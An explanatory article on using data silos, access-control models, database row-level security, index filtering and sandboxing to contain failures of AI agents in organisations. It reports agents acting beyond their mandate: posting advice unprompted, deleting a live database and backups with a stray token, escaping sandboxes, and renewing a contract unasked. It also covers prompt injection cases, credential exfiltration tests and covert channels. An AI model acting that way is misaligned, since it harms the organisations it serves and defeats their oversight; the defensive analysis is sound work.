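# Data isolation as a way to contain AI failures inside organisations

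## Silos, outside models and how an AI failure spreads

Data isolation is the practice of dividing an organisation's data and computer systems so that people and programs in one division cannot use what belongs to another. Banks, hospitals and government departments did this long before they had AI, mostly to keep secrets and satisfy regulators. Isolation has another purpose now that organisations give work to AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. An agent may delete the wrong files or pass on confidential ones, and a boundary between divisions can confine the damage to one of them. It gives much less protection to the data in the agent's own division that the agent has permission to use.

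A silo is a part of an organisation's data and systems that is split off by department, client or country and has its own rules on who may access it. A partition is the technical boundary that enforces a silo, such as a separate database, a separate set of logins or a blocked network route. An organisation can define a silo in a policy document without having a partition to enforce it.

### Why organisations keep silos

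The most obvious reason to separate data inside an organisation is confidentiality. The sales team, for example, does not need to see the salaries that payroll staff handle. Another reason is to manage conflicts of interest, above all in finance, where a firm that executes clients' orders and also trades with its own money could profit from seeing what those clients buy. British regulators call this kind of separation a Chinese wall. *SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls*, in the Financial Conduct Authority's Handbook, lets a firm withhold information held by one part of its business from the people another part serves. The firm then has a defence against complaints that it should have disclosed the information. It must take reasonable steps to keep the wall effective, and must monitor it.

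American law puts a similar duty on brokers, and one case shows how a silo can fail without any AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2023), alleged that the broker Virtu Americas told customers it walled off their order data from its own traders, when practically anyone at the firm could open the database for about fifteen months using two generic usernames and passwords that staff freely shared. The case ended in a consent judgment with a $2.5 million penalty, and Virtu Americas neither admitted nor denied the allegations (SEC, *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC*, 2025).

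Some silos result from data residency requirements or promises to keep data in a named country or region. Others remain after one company buys another and nobody connects their incompatible systems. A merger can also leave data exposed. Virtu has said that its exposure coincided with moving a newly acquired business into a back-office database, according to a Reuters story that KELO-FM carried.

However, *Organizational Silos* (Tagliabue and Lorenzo, 2020), a review of 40 studies, concluded that silos obstruct an organisation's goals because they threaten cooperation inside it. Managers therefore have a standing reason to open them up, and agents probably strengthen that reason, since an agent that can read more can usually do more. In Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's engineers write that giving its AI model Claude enough access to take down an internal service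 is now routine, though they would have refused outright a year earlier.

### How one request travels

Most organisations that use agents rent an external model to run them on, meaning one that another company has built and usually also runs. For example, an invented bank has three silos, which respectively hold 2,000,000 records of retail customers in the EU, 50,000 records of advisory clients in the US and 30,000 staff records. One agent works in each silo, and all three agents use the same external model.

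Suppose a personnel officer asks the staff-records agent how many days of leave an employee has left.

1. The agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions and tools, sends the question to the model company with a list of tools the model may call.
2. The model responds with a structured request, here the name of a leave-lookup tool and an employee number.
3. The harness runs the lookup on the staff database, using a login that the bank has given it.
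4. The harness sends the result to the model company, together with the question and the model's earlier request.
5. The model produces an answer for the officer, or it calls another tool and the cycle starts again from step 2.

OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic's *How tool use works*, both developer documentation, describe essentially the same sequence. In Anthropic's words, the model "never runs anything on its own". Every lookup and change at the bank passes through software that the bank controls, so the bank can put a partition there. The model can request a retail customer's file, but the staff agent's login need not have access to it.

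Step 4 is more concerning because the leave balance has now left the bank as well as the staff silo. The provider must receive the result for the model to use it. Partitioning the bank's databases does not stop this outward flow and can only limit which records are available to send.

The bank can also give up some control over step 3. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the model may go through several rounds before the customer's software receives anything. Some companies let the provider operate the whole harness. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for corporate security chiefs, the provider then takes over much of the work of separating its tenants, the customers or divisions that share a service. The customer still decides which data and applications the agent may use. The guide also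 warns that a harness does not by itself isolate anything.

### Sources of failure and kinds of damage

Abnormal behaviour is action outside the assigned task, and it can begin as a mistake. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes an example from 2026. A Meta engineer posted a technical question on an internal forum, a colleague had an agent analyse it, and the agent posted a reply without permission. The advice was wrong, and an employee who followed it exposed large amounts of company data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. A partition around the agent alone would not have prevented the exposure, because a person changed the settings.

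A model can also misbehave by pursuing a goal in a way nobody asked for. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they force restarts. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox, a confined environment for running programs, to finish a task. Its engineers add that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions, often routes nobody had thought to write down.

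Outsiders can also manipulate an agent, chiefly through prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. An attacker might put the instructions in an email, a web page or a file. The attacker can also trick a user into pasting them in, which security researchers call direct injection. A dishonest employee can manipulate an agent without hidden text. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has the write access needed for both tasks and carries them out. This makes it a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority.

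Real incidents do not always fit one of these headings. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it deleted the company's live database and the attached backups with a single command. A report in the AI Incident Database (2026) says the agent had run into a login problem, set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume, and found an access token (a digital credential that lets its holder use a service) in a file unrelated to its task. Whether this was error or misbehaviour matters little for containment, because the test environment contained a token for the live one, and an attacker could have used it just as well.

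The harm takes three forms, which security specialists call losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Data can reach people who should not have it, as at Meta. An agent can make wrong or destructive changes. One reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). A service can also stop, as at PocketOS, where about 30 hours of disruption followed a destructive change. Agents can cause an outage without deleting anything, for instance by handing tasks back and forth until they exhaust a system's capacity.

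Deletion is easier to recover from than disclosure. An organisation can restore deleted data from a backup that the agent cannot reach, but a backup cannot make disclosed data confidential again.

### Supervising the agent and limiting its reach

An organisation can supervise an agent's actions or limit what it is able to do. The simplest form of supervision is to have the agent ask a person for approval before each risky step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, began this way, and Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of the requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. Anthropic's engineers worry that people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows.

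Automatic supervision is not subject to fatigue, but it still misses things. The classifier that Anthropic built to review Claude Code's actions misses about 17% of overeager ones. Training the model to resist manipulation helps a great deal, but some attacks still succeed. In a prompt injection test against Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has since superseded, attackers succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5 to 6% of cases when they could adapt their approach over 100 attempts.

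Supervision is least effective when the harmful instruction looks legitimate. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that resembled ordinary setup work. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect, and the engineers concede that a human contractor would have done the same. They think blocking access to the file or the outgoing message would have prevented the theft.

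The main argument for limiting what an agent can access is that the limits hold whatever causes the failure, so the people who set them don't need to predict whether the agent will make a mistake, scheme or be tricked. Limits can also make supervision easier. Permission requests fell by 84% after Anthropic confined Claude Code to a sandbox.

But limits on what an agent can reach don't take account of purpose. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier may be on the approved list and the amount under the ceiling, but renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. OpenAI would tie the agent's authority to its task and require independent approval for new commitments. This brings back supervision, but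 only at a few consequential points. The six agencies are more cautious, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The invented bank already exceeds that limit, because its agent reads personnel files.

### Measuring how far a failure can reach

OpenAI offers three measures for comparing deployments. An agent's reachable surface is all the data and systems it can access, every action it can take and every place it can send something. Its effective blast radius is the harm it could still do with all the enforced controls working. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can cause before it needs a further decision from a person or system independent of it.

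The measures give different results for OpenAI's example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it reads sensitive records and prepares messages to outsiders. If a person must approve each message, the agent cannot send one alone. But it has still read the records and may be able to disclose them through another permitted route, so its blast radius is larger than one would expect from the approval step.

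The bank can do a rough version of the calculation with a graph. Each agent, set of records and destination is a point, and an arrow runs from each agent to everything it is allowed to read or send to.

```
retail agent    -- may read -->  2,000,000 EU retail records
advisory agent  -- may read -->     50,000 US advisory records
staff agent     -- may read -->     30,000 staff records

each agent      -- may send -->  the external model
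each agent      -- may send -->  employees in its own silo
```

An arrow stays on the graph unless a technical control would block the action, even if a written policy forbids it. The blast radius of a failing agent is everything that can be reached from it by following the arrows. Measured in records, it is the sum of the sizes of all the record sets reached.

Without partitions, the staff agent can reach all three sets, and its failure puts 2,080,000 records at risk. With partitions, the figure is 30,000. Suppose somebody, perhaps to save time on a report, gives the staff agent an account that also opens the retail database. The agent can now reach the retail records through the shared account, and the figure rises to 2,030,000. The separation between two of the three partitions is gone, although the two databases are still separate and each still requires a login. The shared passwords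 described in the SEC's complaint against Virtu had much the same effect.

A path between silos, systems or agents in the same organisation lets a failure spread from one to another, which is called lateral propagation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe an example in customer support, where an attacker compromises a scheduling component and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

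| Arrangement | Retail agent fails | Advisory agent fails | Staff agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partitions | 2,080,000 | 2,080,000 | 2,080,000 |
| A partition around each silo | 2,000,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Partitions, but retail and staff agents share an account | 2,030,000 | 50,000 | 2,030,000 |

If each agent is equally likely to fail, partitions cut the average from 2,080,000 records to about 693,000, and the shared account brings it back up to 1,370,000. However, partitions protect almost 99% of the bank's records from a failing staff agent but only about 4% from a failing retail agent, because most of the records are in the retail silo. These figures also assume that only one agent fails at a time, which is not a safe assumption when all three depend on one external model.

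A count of records is a crude measure of harm because it gives an advisory client's whole portfolio the same weight as a retail customer's postal address, and it does not distinguish reading data from changing it. Reading alone also does not get data out of the bank. OpenAI notes that data can be disclosed when access to sensitive data is combined with a way to send it outside, so the bank could reduce the harm by removing either the access or the way to send it. However, the staff agent needs to read staff records to do its job, and it must send some of what it reads to the external model to work at all.

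## Dividing databases, search indexes and stored memory

Anyone building a partition must first specify which reads and writes it should refuse. Computer scientists worked out rules for this decades before agents existed, first for military computers and later for financial firms, and ordinary databases can enforce versions of them fairly well. But AI systems also copy what they read into places that older software did not have, such as document indexes, conversation memory and a model's own weights. These copies can combine data from two silos even when the underlying databases stay separate.

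### Rules for reading and writing

The Bell-LaPadula model, from the 1970s, protects confidentiality. Every record and every running program has a label, and the computer compares the two labels before each read or write. Military labels form a ranking from unclassified to top secret. A bank's departments have no such ranking, so its labels work better as sets of silos, such as {staff} or {retail, staff}, with the empty set for public information. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives the rules in the form below, along with those of the Biba model, which are their mirror image.

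```
Bell-LaPadula (C = confidentiality label)
  read  only if  C(program) ≥ C(record)
  write only if  C(program) ≤ C(record)

Biba (I = integrity label)
  read  only if  I(program) ≤ I(record)
  write only if  I(program) ≥ I(record)
```

When labels are sets, A ≥ B means that A contains every silo in B. The invented bank's staff agent has the label {staff}, so Bell-LaPadula's rule against reading up lets it read staff and public records but not retail records. The rule against writing down stops the agent from copying a salary onto a public page.

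The write rule matters because a reader can undo a read restriction by making a copy. In Sandhu's example, Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick opens it in a text editor that Harry supplied, and the editor copies the file, without Dick's knowledge, to a place where Harry can open it. Under Bell-LaPadula, the copy would keep the original's label, so Harry still could not read it.

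Sandhu applies the write rule to programs but not to people, because an organisation trusts a cleared employee to leave secrets out of a public document, whereas a program may contain hidden instructions. The rule should apply to an AI agent as it does to Harry's text editor. Even though the agent does a clerk's work, it should not get a clerk's exemption, because it is open to prompt injection.

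The model does not prevent harm within a single label. Sandhu points out that if Harry had the same clearance as Tom and Dick, the rules would not stop the theft. The staff agent can show one employee's file to the wrong person in the personnel department, or delete all 30,000 records, without breaking either rule.

Both rules also apply to the external model. Sending a staff record to the model company is a write, so the bank must treat that company as cleared for staff data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) argues more generally that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it, and that using a hosted service calls for a separate decision. The bank has to make that decision for each of its three silos. The model company is then cleared for all three, and the separation depends partly on how well that company keeps the bank's requests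 apart.

The Biba model protects the integrity of data by giving high labels to information that the organisation relies on. A program may not read anything with a lower label than its own or write to anything with a higher one. Suppose a bank gives its payroll table a high label and incoming email a low one. An agent that reads job applicants' emails must then have a low label too, so it cannot change a salary even if an email contains hidden instructions to do so.

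But a lot of office work consists of acting on what outsiders send. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) built an agent that writes a complete plan before it uses any tool, and a checker that rejects plans which break confidentiality or integrity rules. They tested the system on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and prompt injection attacks. With the checks on, the type of attack they tried never succeeded. However, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the integrity checks rejected plans that passed untrusted tool results into more sensitive actions.

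Sandhu notes that if an organisation uses one label for both purposes, the two models together let a program read and write only data that carries the program's own label. Each label then becomes a silo, with no data flowing in or out.

The third set of rules suits the bank's advisory business. In 1989 Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned the financial industry's Chinese wall into a mathematical model in which what someone may read depends on what they have already read. The model puts all records about one company into a dataset, and groups the datasets of competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. It has two rules:

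- A reader may open a record if, for every record they have opened before, the new one concerns the same company or belongs to a different class.
- A reader may write to a company's dataset if the first rule allows access to it and they can read no confidential information about any other company.

Suppose the bank's advisory clients include two competing airlines, Northern Air and Southern Air, and a brewer called Dale. An adviser's agent makes five requests, one after another.

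| Request | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read Northern Air's file | Yes | The agent has read nothing yet |
| Write to Northern Air's file | Yes | It has read only Northern Air |
| Read Dale's file | Yes | Dale is in a different class |
| Write to Northern Air's file | No | It could carry Dale's information across |
| Read Southern Air's file | No | Southern Air competes with Northern Air |

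The fourth refusal prevents an indirect leak. A colleague who advises one of Dale's rivals may also be allowed to read Northern Air's file, and could find Dale's plans there.

Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024), in *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, checked the model's theorems by computer and drew attention to this loss of write access, which the 1989 rules only imply. An agent that has read two companies' files can write to neither, so an assistant that reads several clients' files to prepare an adviser's week could not save a note in any of them. The original wording was also unclear enough that Capozucca and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether permission to write includes permission to read. They mention an established Unix version of the model that replaces the write rule with its own mechanism. A bank buying a product that advertises Chinese walls should probably ask which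 rules the product enforces.

### What an agent "has read" after its context is wiped

A Chinese wall needs a history of what each reader has accessed. Brewer and Nash keep this history in a table with a row for each reader and a column for each record, and every cell starts as false. This fits human advisers reasonably well, because people remember what they read. But an agent works from its context, the text that the harness sends to the model during a task, and many harnesses discard that text when the task ends.

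Bell-LaPadula handles this better. The lecture slides *EITA25 Lect12 Security Models* (Stankovski Wagner, 2020) note that the model assumes a program has no internal memory and holds only the information in whatever it has open at that moment. An agent whose context has just been wiped nearly fits this assumption, so an administrator might be tempted to wipe its row in the history table too.

Brewer and Nash define the reader as a human being, because if each combination of a person and a running program had its own row in the access history, one person could open two competitors' files by using two programs. The same problem arises with agents. Suppose an adviser asks about Northern Air on Monday, the harness wipes the context, and the adviser asks about Southern Air on Tuesday. The adviser has then seen answers from both files, even though no single run of the model had read both. The access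 history should therefore be kept for each adviser and applied from the start of every new run.

When an agent runs on a schedule with no person reading along, its history has to stay attached to anything the run saves. If the agent saves a summary of Northern Air's file, a later run that loads the summary has in effect read the file.

A recent definition handles this more directly by looking at where outgoing information came from. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, make data isolation one of four conditions for a secure action. Whenever an agent sends some content *x* to a destination through a tool, the condition is:

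```
for every source s in L(x) and every destination d:
    the pair (s, d) must be in R
```

L(x) is the set of sources that the content x came from, and R is the organisation's list of permitted flows. Suppose the staff agent emails a manager a message drawn from an employee's record and the bank's leave policy. L(x) then has two members, and the manager must be entitled to information from both. This applies whether the agent read the record a second ago or last month.

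L(x) is hard to compute because a language model mixes everything in its context, and no one can reliably trace a sentence in its output to the passages that produced it. Siu and colleagues present L as an ideal that real systems can only approximate. The cautious approximation, which Sandhu describes for ordinary programs, is to assume that if nobody knows what a program does internally, everything it reads flows into everything it writes. For an agent, "has read" then covers anything that could still affect its output. Wiping the context reduces what counts as read, but only if no copy survives in another store. Information-flow control, which applies rules that follow each piece of data after a read, is meant to improve on this worst-case assumption.

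### Enforcing the rules in a database

The bank can enforce its silos in several ways, which differ mainly in how many things must work correctly. The strongest is to give each silo its own database system and encryption key. A faulty query on the staff system cannot return retail records, because that system does not hold any. Anyone who copies the retail disks gets unreadable data unless they can also use the retail key. However, encryption adds little if the staff agent's login has permission to decrypt retail data through the key-management service.

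The next option is a shared system with separate accounts, where each silo has its own tables and login, and the database software rejects requests from the wrong login. This costs less to run than three systems, but an administrator's account can open everything, and an outage hits all three silos at once. The separation also fails if somebody widens one account's permissions, as happened when the bank's staff agent received an account that could open the retail database.

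Row-level security goes further and puts all three silos in one table, where the database software decides row by row what each login can see. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the bank could write:

```
ALTER TABLE records ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY staff_only ON records
  TO staff_agent
  USING (silo = 'staff');
```

An officer asks how much leave employee 4417 has left, and the agent's lookup tool produces this query:

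```
SELECT name, leave_days FROM records WHERE employee_no = 4417;
```

1. The harness logs in to the database as `staff_agent` and sends the query.
2. The database finds the policy that applies to that login on that table.
3. It adds the policy's condition, so the query in effect ends with `WHERE employee_no = 4417 AND silo = 'staff'`.
4. It returns one row, which the harness passes to the model.

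If an injected instruction makes the agent send `SELECT * FROM records` instead, the database adds the same condition and returns 30,000 rows. Without the condition, it would return 2,080,000. A query about a retail customer returns no rows and no error message. The condition also applies to rows that the agent adds or changes, so the agent cannot move a record into the retail silo.

Row-level security has gaps that matter more with agents. Administrators bypass the policies and, by default, so does the account that owns the table. A developer who connects the agent through the owner's account, perhaps to make testing easier, switches the protection off without noticing. Some applications use one shared login for every silo and set a session variable to select the silo. An agent that can write its own SQL can change that variable.

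PostgreSQL can also reveal that a hidden record exists. Its checks for duplicate numbers ignore row-level policies, so an attempt to add a record can fail because a hidden one already has the same number. Sandhu calls indirect signals like this covert channels and treats them as an engineering problem outside the scope of access rules.

The weakest way to divide a database is a filter in application code. The database returns whatever the application asks for, so programmers must remember to add `silo = 'staff'` to every query. This can work for a fixed lookup tool that accepts only an employee number. It protects nothing if the agent also has a general tool for running queries, because the agent can leave the condition out. Even in conventional software, one forgotten filter among hundreds is enough to let data cross between silos.

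A bug in a service's code can expose data even when nobody is attacking it and no model misbehaves. On 1 May 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, released a server that used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. According to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, the server let products such as ChatGPT and Copilot interact with customers' work data. On 4 June Asana found a bug that, according to its letter to customers, "could have potentially exposed certain information" to other users of the server. UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes the letter, thinks the bug had been there since the server's release about five weeks earlier.

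Asana took the server offline, corrected the code and wrote to customers on 16 June. It estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected, according to the security vendor Nudge Security. Nothing indicated that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. Asana still asked customers to check what they had recently obtained from the server and delete anything that was not theirs, a remedy that depends on the recipients' cooperation.

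Asana's customers could not have fixed this themselves, because the faulty boundary was in Asana's code, but they had some control over how much data was exposed. UpGuard reports that the exposure was limited to projects, tasks and other items that a connected user had permission to access. A company that connected an account with access to two projects would presumably have exposed less than one that connected a manager's account.

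### Document indexes and embeddings

Most company AI assistants search documents before answering questions. Indexing software cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the software turns it into an embedding too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and adds them to the model's context.

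The indexing software has to read everything it indexes, so a single index of all the bank's documents contains text from all three silos, even if the source databases keep them apart. The indexer must therefore copy each document's label and access list along with its text, and the search software must apply them.

The search can apply access permissions before or after it ranks the passages. If it filters first, it picks the nearest passages from only the documents the user may read. Filtering afterwards means picking the nearest passages from the whole index and then discarding the forbidden ones.

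Filtering after the search is easier to add to an existing index, but it works badly for small silos. Suppose the bank's index has one passage per record and the search returns the ten nearest. Staff passages make up 30,000 of 2,080,000, or about 1.4%. If a question were equally likely to match any passage, the ten results would include 0.14 staff passages on average, and about 86% of searches would return nothing the staff agent could use. The search would have to fetch about 690 passages to get ten usable ones. Questions about staff leave match staff records far better than chance, so the real loss would be smaller, but it would still fall mostly on the smaller silos, while retail users would lose hardly anything.

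Filtering after the search also risks exposing forbidden material, because the software has already fetched the passages and a mistake in the last step releases them. Even when the filter works, the number of missing results or a visible title can reveal that something exists. Filtering before the search avoids most of this, but it can slow down a large index because fast search methods rely on shortcuts tuned for the whole collection. Giving each silo its own index removes the need for a silo filter but means maintaining three indexes.

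Some developers rely on instructing the model not to reveal certain passages. This does not partition the data, because the passages are already in the model's context. The bank has therefore sent them to the model company, and nothing keeps them from the user if the model fails to follow the instruction.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and files, has two of these controls. According to Microsoft's documentation, each request runs with the permissions of the person who makes it, so Copilot should never use a document that person could not open. An organisation can also set a rule that Copilot must not process items with a given sensitivity label, such as "Confidential". Copilot can still find a labelled item and list it among its sources, but it should not use the contents.

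The second rule failed in early 2026. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, which attributes the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up confidential emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not seem to be affected. Customers had first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February.

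A writer for Office 365 IT Pros also tested the repaired rule by sending a message labelled confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose its contents. This is how the rule should work, but the reply still confirms that the project exists. The writer also asks how the fault got through testing, since confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items.

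The damage was probably smaller than the headlines suggested. The advisory describes a failure of the label rule, which was separate from the check on each user's permissions. If that check held, people received summaries only of emails they could already open. But companies use such labels to keep an AI system from processing certain messages at all, and that protection failed. A summary is also easier than the original email to paste into another document without noticing where it came from.

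The label rule has limits even when it works. According to Microsoft, it doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and Copilot's data-loss controls don't scan files that a user uploads into a prompt. A policy change can take up to four hours to apply. Any index that stores copies of permissions has a similar delay, during which someone who has lost access to a document may still get answers from it.

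Embeddings need protection too, because someone who has an embedding and can use the model that produced it can often recover much of a short passage, and can certainly test guesses about what the passage contains. A team might assume that a list of several hundred numbers is anonymous and copy it into a shared analytics system. An embedding of a staff record should stay in the staff silo with the record.

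### Memory, caches and fine-tuned models

Many agents keep notes between tasks, such as a user's preferences or a summary of earlier conversations. These notes can undo the separation that wiping the context achieves. Siu and colleagues give the example of a cooking assistant that learns one user's grocery budget and later mentions it to another user. In a more serious case, a coding agent sees an administrator's credentials while fixing a test database on day one and uses them on day five for an unrelated check of the live system.

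The bank would have the same problem if its three agents shared a memory service. The staff agent might record that an employee is on sick leave, and the retail agent might retrieve that record when the employee calls as a customer. Each silo needs its own memory, which usually has to be separated by user as well.

Memory can also carry false information forward. Siu and colleagues describe a malicious document that leads an agent to store a note that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights to every database. When Alice later asks for restricted data, the agent treats her as entitled to it. The false note doesn't affect the partition if the database checks Alice's rights itself, but it opens the partition if the agent decides who may see what.

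Researchers have measured these leaks surprisingly little. Siu and colleagues point out that standard tests clear an agent's context between tasks, so they miss information that travels from one session to the next. They analysed 87 papers on agent security and found that few defences deal with data isolation, and that those that do mostly confine whole sessions or files rather than check individual data flows.

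Girrens and Wang built a test that keeps state between requests by turning AgentDojo's single tasks into sequences in which a later request depends on something the agent stored earlier. In their example, an agent retrieves an invoice on Monday that contains an attacker's bank account, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". Their system stores each result with its security label and shows the planning model only a description of what is stored, never the contents.

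Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases with the checks on. When a useful earlier result was available, the agent retrieved it 89.9% of the time, compared with 95.4% without the checks, so memory was still useful with the labels. But completed tasks dropped from 62.5% to 35.3%, for much the same reason as in the single-task test. The experiment covers outsiders who plant material in one agent's memory, and does not measure how often one tenant sees another's data, which is what the bank would most like to know.

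Caches save time and money by keeping earlier work, and they come in two types with very different risks. An answer cache stores complete answers and reuses them for similar questions. Suppose a personnel officer asks why employee 4417 is absent and the cache keeps the reply. If a retail clerk then asks nearly the same question, a shared cache may return the stored answer without querying the staff database, bypassing its row-level security. The cache therefore has to check the new user's silo and permissions before it reuses an answer. Zhou and Zhang note that a cached result can also remain after someone loses access to its source.

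A prompt cache stores the model's intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them only when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text. It doesn't return another user's answer, but a prompt whose opening is in the cache gets a faster response, so someone can submit a guess and learn from the response time whether another user recently sent the same text. This is another covert channel of the kind Sandhu describes. The guess has to match exactly, which mostly limits the risk to predictable text, such as a standard disciplinary form with one name to fill in. If the model company separates caches only by customer account, the bank is protected from other banks, but its own silos share a cache unless each has a separate account.

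Fine-tuning is the hardest case. It trains a model further on an organisation's own examples, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A model trained on personnel files may repeat parts of them if given the right prompt. The information is spread through the weights, so there is no row to hide or passage to filter out. Only people entitled to see everything in the training data should therefore be able to query the model.

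Under Bell-LaPadula, information made by combining two sources takes the smallest label that includes both, so a model trained on retail and staff records gets the label {retail, staff}. Neither the retail agent nor the staff agent may then use it. If the bank wants fine-tuned models for ordinary work, it needs one per silo, and a routing error that sends a retail question to the staff model would bypass every database partition. Removing one person's data from a trained model is also difficult, and the only sure way is to retrain it without that data.

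For most purposes, the bank would do better to keep confidential records out of fine-tuning and supply them through retrieval, where it can still check permissions for each request. It can then use fine-tuning to teach the model things that are not secret, such as the format of a letter.

### Questions that need two silos

Dividing data also blocks some legitimate work. Suppose the bank's fraud team wants to know which employees have retail accounts with suspicious transactions. Without partitions, one query would answer this. With them, the staff agent can list the employees and the retail agent can list the suspicious accounts, but neither may read the other's list.

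The bank could run a separate program with the label {retail, staff}, which may read both silos. Its output would carry the same label, so neither department's agent could receive it. Either a person cleared for both silos would have to read it, or an authorised official would have to declassify part of it, which means releasing that part to a less restricted place. The official might release only the number of employees involved, although someone who requests enough of these counts can sometimes identify the employees.

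The number of possible labels doubles with each added silo. Three silos allow eight labels, including the public one, and twenty allow more than a million. In practice, organisations need few of them. Sandhu cites a military scheme with four secrecy levels and eight projects that used 21 of its 1,024 possible labels. The bank could probably list the joint questions it needs to answer and make somebody responsible for each.

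Brewer and Nash prove that under a Chinese wall policy, a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict-of-interest class. If that class contains five car makers, the firm needs at least five analysts. It may need more, because if all five also choose to work on the same oil company, nobody is left who may read its rival's files. Using agents doesn't lower this minimum, since the access history is attached to the person who reads the answers, and starting more runs doesn't give the bank more advisers. Covering for a sick colleague also becomes harder, because a manager has to check what the replacement has already read.

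By design, no adviser may ever compare Northern Air's confidential figures with Southern Air's, even where the comparison would help both clients. As a way round this, Brewer and Nash let everyone read sanitised information, which disguises the companies it came from. They assume that good disguise is possible, and add that it needs enough data to stop readers from working out the source. Disguise would fail with two airlines, because an adviser who knows Northern Air's fuel costs and sees the average for both can calculate Southern Air's.

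## Confining the running agent and its network traffic

Database partitions determine which records an agent can obtain. Once it has them, the agent can copy them into a file, pass them to another program or send them to an outside address, so the bank also needs to confine the agent while it runs.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it disclosed the data to nobody but the customer. It might do its job badly, which leaves wrong results as evidence, or it might pass the data to the program's owner, which usually leaves no sign.

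Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious. The program can save the data in a file that its owner can open, or keep it in memory until the owner next runs the program. It can also encode a little data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see.

Other covert channels need no permission to write anything. Many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. A program can therefore hold a file open to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0, and a partner program can read the signal by trying to open the same file. Two more files serve as a clock to synchronise the two programs. A program can also signal by switching between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, because other programs on the machine can detect the change in speed.

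Lampson used the term covert channel only for this last kind of path, which nobody intended to carry information at all. He distinguished it from storage, such as files, and from legitimate channels, such as the bill. Later writers use the term in a broader sense that would include the file locks.

The simplest solution is total isolation, where the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson thought this impractical, since even reading a file requires calling the operating system. He proposed instead that a confined program may call another only if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. The invented bank cannot confine the model company's servers, so under this rule, as under Bell-LaPadula's write rule, it must trust that company.

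For the remaining channels, Lampson proposed that the customer should decide in advance what goes into them. The customer could work out the bill from a published price list, for example. The operating system could hide changes in workload by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. This can waste a lot of computing time, so he also suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

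Limiting the rate of a covert channel protects large collections of data much better than small secrets. Suppose the bank limits a channel to one bit per second, and each of its 30,000 staff records takes up 1,000 bytes. Leaking all the records would take about seven and a half years, but leaking a 20-character password would take under three minutes.

Most failing agents don't need a covert channel to leak data. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that a malicious user with a high clearance can compromise secret data without one. The same is true of an agent that is allowed to read staff records and has an ordinary network connection, so most of the practical work goes into controlling access to files and connections.

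### What each layer blocks

Suppose a personnel officer asks the staff agent to add up the leave days in a spreadsheet, and the agent writes a small program to do it. Text hidden in the spreadsheet causes the agent to add commands that look for the retail team's folder, delete a backup and send the staff file to a stranger. Without confinement, the program can do anything the officer's account can do.

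A process sandbox makes the operating system check the program's requests against a set of rules. The rules might allow writing in only one folder and refuse all network connections, so both the deletion and the sending would fail. They often allow reading more widely, because programs need shared libraries and settings, so the retail folder is protected from reading only if the rules exclude it. The program also shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in the kernel could let the program escape the sandbox.

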